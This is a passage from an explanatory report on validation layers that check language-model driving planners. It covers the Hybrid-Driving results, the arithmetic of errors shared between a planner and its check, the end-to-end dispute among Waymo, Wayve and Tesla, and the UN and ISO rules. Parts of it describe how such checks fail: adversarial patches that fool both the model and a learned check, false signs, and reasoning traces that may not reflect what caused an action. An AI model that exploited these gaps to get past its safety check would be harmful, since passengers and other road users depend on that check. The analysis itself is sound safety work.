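NVIDIA does not report how often the classical stack overrules the AI. The CLA's active safety features helped it earn a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. But the tests use planned situations, so the rating is weak evidence of how well the two stacks work together in unusual ones. The CLA is also a level 2 car, so its driver provides a further check.

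### Adding rules to a language model

Research designs offer some measurements of what rules can add. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Hybrid-Driving* (2025), had GPT-3.5 choose manoeuvres for a car in a simple motorway simulator. Their system limits the model's options before it chooses, instead of rejecting its choice afterwards:

1. The program looks at the nearest threat in front of the car, behind it and in each neighbouring lane. It calculates the time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
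2. It converts each time into a danger level. A time of four seconds or more scores 0, a time below one second scores 4, and an empty area scores −1.
3. It combines the levels into one risk score, with weights of 0.3 for the front and rear and 0.2 for each side.
4. It looks up similar scenes in a knowledge graph, a record of which scenes followed which manoeuvres in about 100,000 simulated frames. The risk of a manoeuvre is the average risk of the scenes that followed it, weighted by how often each occurred.
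5. Handwritten rules remove manoeuvres that are plainly unreasonable. GPT-3.5 then chooses from the rest, with the risk scores in its prompt.

For example, a car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 15 metres ahead has 1.5 seconds to collision, which gives a danger level of 3. If braking in similar scenes led to a risk of 0.2 in 80 cases and 1.2 in the other 20, the score for braking is (80 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.2) / 100, or 0.4.

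The researchers ran each version 40 times in three kinds of traffic. A run consisted of 30 decisions and counted as a success if the car hit nothing.

| Traffic | GPT-3.5 alone | With knowledge graph | With rules | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, light | 7.5% | 17.5% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Five lanes, denser | 12.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| Five lanes, densest | 7.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |

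The rules and the graph worked much better together than either did alone, probably because the graph covered situations that the rules did not. A graph built only from four-lane traffic did nearly as well on five lanes, with success rates of 70% and 40%.

Even the best version crashed in eight of its 40 runs in the easiest traffic. Its lead over DiLu, an earlier system that gives a language model a memory of past driving, was 7.5 to 10 percentage points, or three to four runs out of 40, which could be due to chance.

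GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its poor results alone are weak evidence about current models. A more basic limit is that the simulator supplied the true position and speed of every vehicle, so the experiment tested whether rules can correct bad decisions but not whether they can correct a false description of the scene.

In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to plan the car's behaviour and added a safety verifier as a shield. In one study, the model's decisions fed into model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly calculates the best steering and acceleration for the next few seconds within set limits. In the other, the model worked with a state machine, a program that allows only certain changes from one manoeuvre to another. The paper reports better driving and safety than leading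 methods. Both studies were done in simulation, so they don't show how well the verifier would work with noisy sensors.

### Errors that the model and the check share

A check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the model. For example, suppose a model proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the check misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles.

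Now suppose that a fifth of the dangerous proposals come from an error that the check shares, such as a mistake in the object list that both of them use. The check misses all of these and 1% of the rest:

share missed = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

A dangerous path now gets through about once every 480,000 miles, a rate about 21 times higher. The table shows the average distance between such paths for other values.

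| Share of dangerous proposals from shared errors | Check misses 1% of the others | Check misses 0.1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million miles | 100 million miles |
| 1% | 5.0 million miles | 9.1 million miles |
| 5% | 1.7 million miles | 2.0 million miles |
| 20% | 481,000 miles | 498,000 miles |

If the check shares a fifth of the model's errors, making it ten times better at catching the rest adds less than 4% to the distance. The developer would gain far more by giving the check its own source of information.

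Different kinds of sensors can provide an independent check. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects, and radar measures their speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo found that its models saw much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than when it removed one or more of them, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. In a car that has only cameras, any check has to use the same images as the model.

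Some information comes only from cameras, though. Lidar and radar can't reliably tell a red light from a green one or read a closure sign. A detailed map can record where lights and permanent signs stand, but not a light's current colour. A second image-recognition program with different training might share fewer of the model's errors, but glare could cause both to fail.

### What a check would catch

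No company or research team has published a test of one validation layer against hallucination, bias, privacy leakage and adversarial input together. The answers in this table are therefore inferred from what a check on the path can examine.

| Fault | What the car does | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a pedestrian in the road | Drives towards the person | Yes, if lidar or radar detects them |
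| The model calls a red light green | Enters the junction | Only if another program reads the light correctly |
| The model invents an animal | Brakes on an empty road | Probably not |
| The model yields less often to some people | Passes them at the kerb | Only where the law requires it to stop |
| The model reveals who is in the car | Drives normally | No |
| A printed patch hides a pedestrian from the camera | Drives towards the person | Yes, if lidar or radar detects them |
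| A false sign tells the car to turn | Makes a legal turn | No |

A check works best against hallucinations that send the car towards something solid. Needless braking is harder to catch because a slower path rarely looks dangerous. The check could reject braking that would cause a rear-end collision. But if the model is braking for a real animal, rejecting the braking could kill the animal or injure the people in the car, so the check would need strong evidence that the road ahead was empty.

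Developers want language models for rare scenes, but driving decisions in those scenes are also hard to check. For example, if Waymo's VLM missed a burning vehicle, a path past it could still be legal and free of obstacles, so a layer that checked only for collisions and traffic offences would not reject it.

Independent checks can miss bias because they assess one path at a time, and each decision to drive past a person at the kerb may be legal. The unfairness appears only across thousands of decisions, so finding it requires an audit of the logs.

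Checking the path does not protect privacy, and it may even add to the data a company holds, since engineers will want a recording of each rejected path and the scene around it.

Attackers may also target the check. In simulated tests by Fernandez and colleagues, patches designed for one driving model often fooled others, so a learned check that relies on camera images could fail along with the model. Malicious text is easier to guard against, because the wording on a billboard cannot make a check approve a path into a pedestrian if the check never receives that text.

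### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Developers disagree about whether a separate check is needed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard software at Waymo, argued in August 2026 that better AI alone won't make driverless cars safe. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he told Axios, and a car cannot start over after a mistake. He added that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. The interview and Waymo's accompanying post give no figure for that standard, so outsiders can't test the claim.

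The best published arguments on the other side are from late 2025, before Thirumalai's interview. Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, made one in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, saying that systems which combine rules with a learned stack can often get "the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. The objection has some force, because a rigid rule could stop the car from making a sensible manoeuvre while the learned planner still made errors that no rule covered.

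Kendall said that developers "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the architecture must support a convincing argument for its safety. But he rejects the demand for strict interpretability, and considers it naive to expect that anyone could trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code.

In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues that engineers would struggle to write down how people make judgements on the road, but a network can learn this from their driving. His example is a car that must decide whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Training the whole network together also uses errors in the final steering to correct every earlier stage.

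The puddle example is a good argument against handwritten planners but a weaker one against an independent check. A check only has to confirm that the oncoming lane is empty for long enough, not decide whether avoiding the puddle is worthwhile. A check that forbade every crossing of the centre line would get in the way, so its traffic rules need exceptions, and those exceptions require some of the judgement that Elluswamy wants the network to learn.

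Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries and robotaxis, claims to have the advantages of both designs. Its *Redefining safety* describes an end-to-end trained system that is "fully interpretable" and has several layers of redundancy in hardware and software. If a fault occurs, the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. *Redefining safety* gives no measurements to support the claim of full interpretability, and that claim is hard to reconcile with Kendall's view of complex machines.

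The designs may be more similar than the argument suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its network end to end. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though the article reports finding no detailed explanation of it. Wayve has also described an emergency reflex that can use additional sensors. Much of the dispute is therefore about how separate the safety component should be and whether anyone can test it on its own.

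All the companies have money at stake. Stricter safety standards would favour Waymo, according to Axios, because it has years of driving data that newer rivals lack. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), and Waabi has secured up to $1 billion from investors including Uber, according to Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026). Both raised money on the promise that a single learned model can be extended quickly to new places and vehicles. Optimism about self-driving has also lifted Tesla's share price.

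Waymo's position is better supported on the narrow question of whether a learned planner needs an independent check. Its critics show that rules make poor planners, and Kendall accepts that hallucinations need an architectural remedy. None of them shows that a learned planner is safe enough to drive a car without an independent system that can veto its decisions.

### What crash records can show

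Crash records measure the safety of the whole system. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles, and in an earlier post it claimed over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is evidence that its combination of sensors, maps, models and checks works where Waymo operates. It does not show whether the VLM prevented crashes, made errors that would have caused crashes if the validation layer had not caught them, or made no difference.

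Whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers is also contested. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knows. Comparing companies is harder still. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that one could not compare Waymo's system statistically with another because the industry lacks common safety measures.

Tesla's driverless record is too short to prove much. According to a report quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), Elluswamy said on an earnings call that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". He presented this as support for using only cameras. Tesla decides what counts as notable, and the distance is less than 0.2% of Waymo's.

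If incidents happen at random at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in 380,000 miles is:

P(no incidents) = e^(−380,000 × λ)

A car with one incident every 127,000 miles would still have a 5% chance of a clean record over Tesla's distance, so a clean record cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. In the invented example with shared errors, a dangerous path got through every 480,000 miles. If each one caused a notable incident, the car would have about a 45% chance of a clean record over the same distance.

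Waymo has driven far enough to distinguish a rate of one dangerous path every 10 million miles from one every 480,000 miles. In 200 million miles, the first rate would produce about 20 cases and the second about 416. Dangerous paths usually do not end in a crash, so Waymo would have to look for them in its own logs. The most informative figures it could publish are how often the checking layer rejects the model's path, how many of those rejections were justified, and how many of the rejected paths began with an error by the VLM.

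Wayve's London service can't yet provide comparable evidence, because a clean record there would partly reflect the skill of the human driver in each car. Wayve (2026) describes the rides it launched with Uber in September as supervised. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars operate under a private hire licence, which requires a human driver. A permit route for driverless taxis opened in May, but the service did not use it.

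### What standards and rules require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international standards that deal with the kind of failure language models produce. It covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A vision-language model that reports a pedestrian who isn't there fits, because no part has broken and the code may contain no bug. Developers who follow the standard identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and search for conditions they have not thought of.

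ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, testing, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. Neither document requires a particular design, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is also provisional, and ISO normally reviews it within three years.

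The United Nations went further on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which governments write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise each other's approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), both were expected to take effect about a month later. New UN Regulations such as No. 185 normally take at least six months, so No. 185 is more likely to take effect in early 2027.

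The rules require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, record safety-related data and monitor performance after release. They must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

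The rules set goals without prescribing technology, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, so they do not require manufacturers to add a validation layer. A pure end-to-end car could win approval if its maker proved that it was safe. A separate check may make safety easier to prove, since engineers can test the check on its own.

Some language models in cars fall outside these rules. The rules cover only systems that perform the entire driving task, so they do not apply to a level 2 car like the CLA. The UN's definition of the driving task also excludes choosing the destination and route, so a cabin assistant that misunderstands a request and sends the car to the wrong town has not failed at that task.

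Draft guidance from spring 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, touches on several faults that a check on the path would miss:

- **Needless braking:** The car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, which could cover repeated stops for objects that do not exist.
- **Instructions from officials:** The car needs a strategy for detecting and following the instructions of road-safety agents, including written signs. The manufacturer may use remote help or let the agent drive the car.
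- **Unequal treatment:** A proposal from the European Commission says that tests should represent a broad range of other road users' behaviour and characteristics.
- **Causes of crashes:** If a car is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the automated system contributed, the manufacturer must show how it dealt with the problem before approval.

The last of these could be difficult for a car that uses a language model, because the model's reasoning trace may not reflect what caused the car's action. The guidance explains the rules but adds no obligations. UN delegates were still discussing revisions in September.

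Specific requirements for AI are at an earlier stage. A UN group's draft reference document from April, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers end-to-end systems. It sorts the risks of AI into five stages, from specification to monitoring in use, and offers initial ways to manage them. The UN group responsible for automated driving plans at least two rounds of amendments to the June rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

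National positions differ mainly in who approves vehicles. The EU approves them before sale and has had its own rules for fully automated ones since 2022. China told the UN working party in January 2026 that it was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global draft. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its representative praised the draft at the same session and said the country intended to publish it for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Publishing the text would not bind American carmakers, because the regulation takes effect there only if the government writes it into US law.
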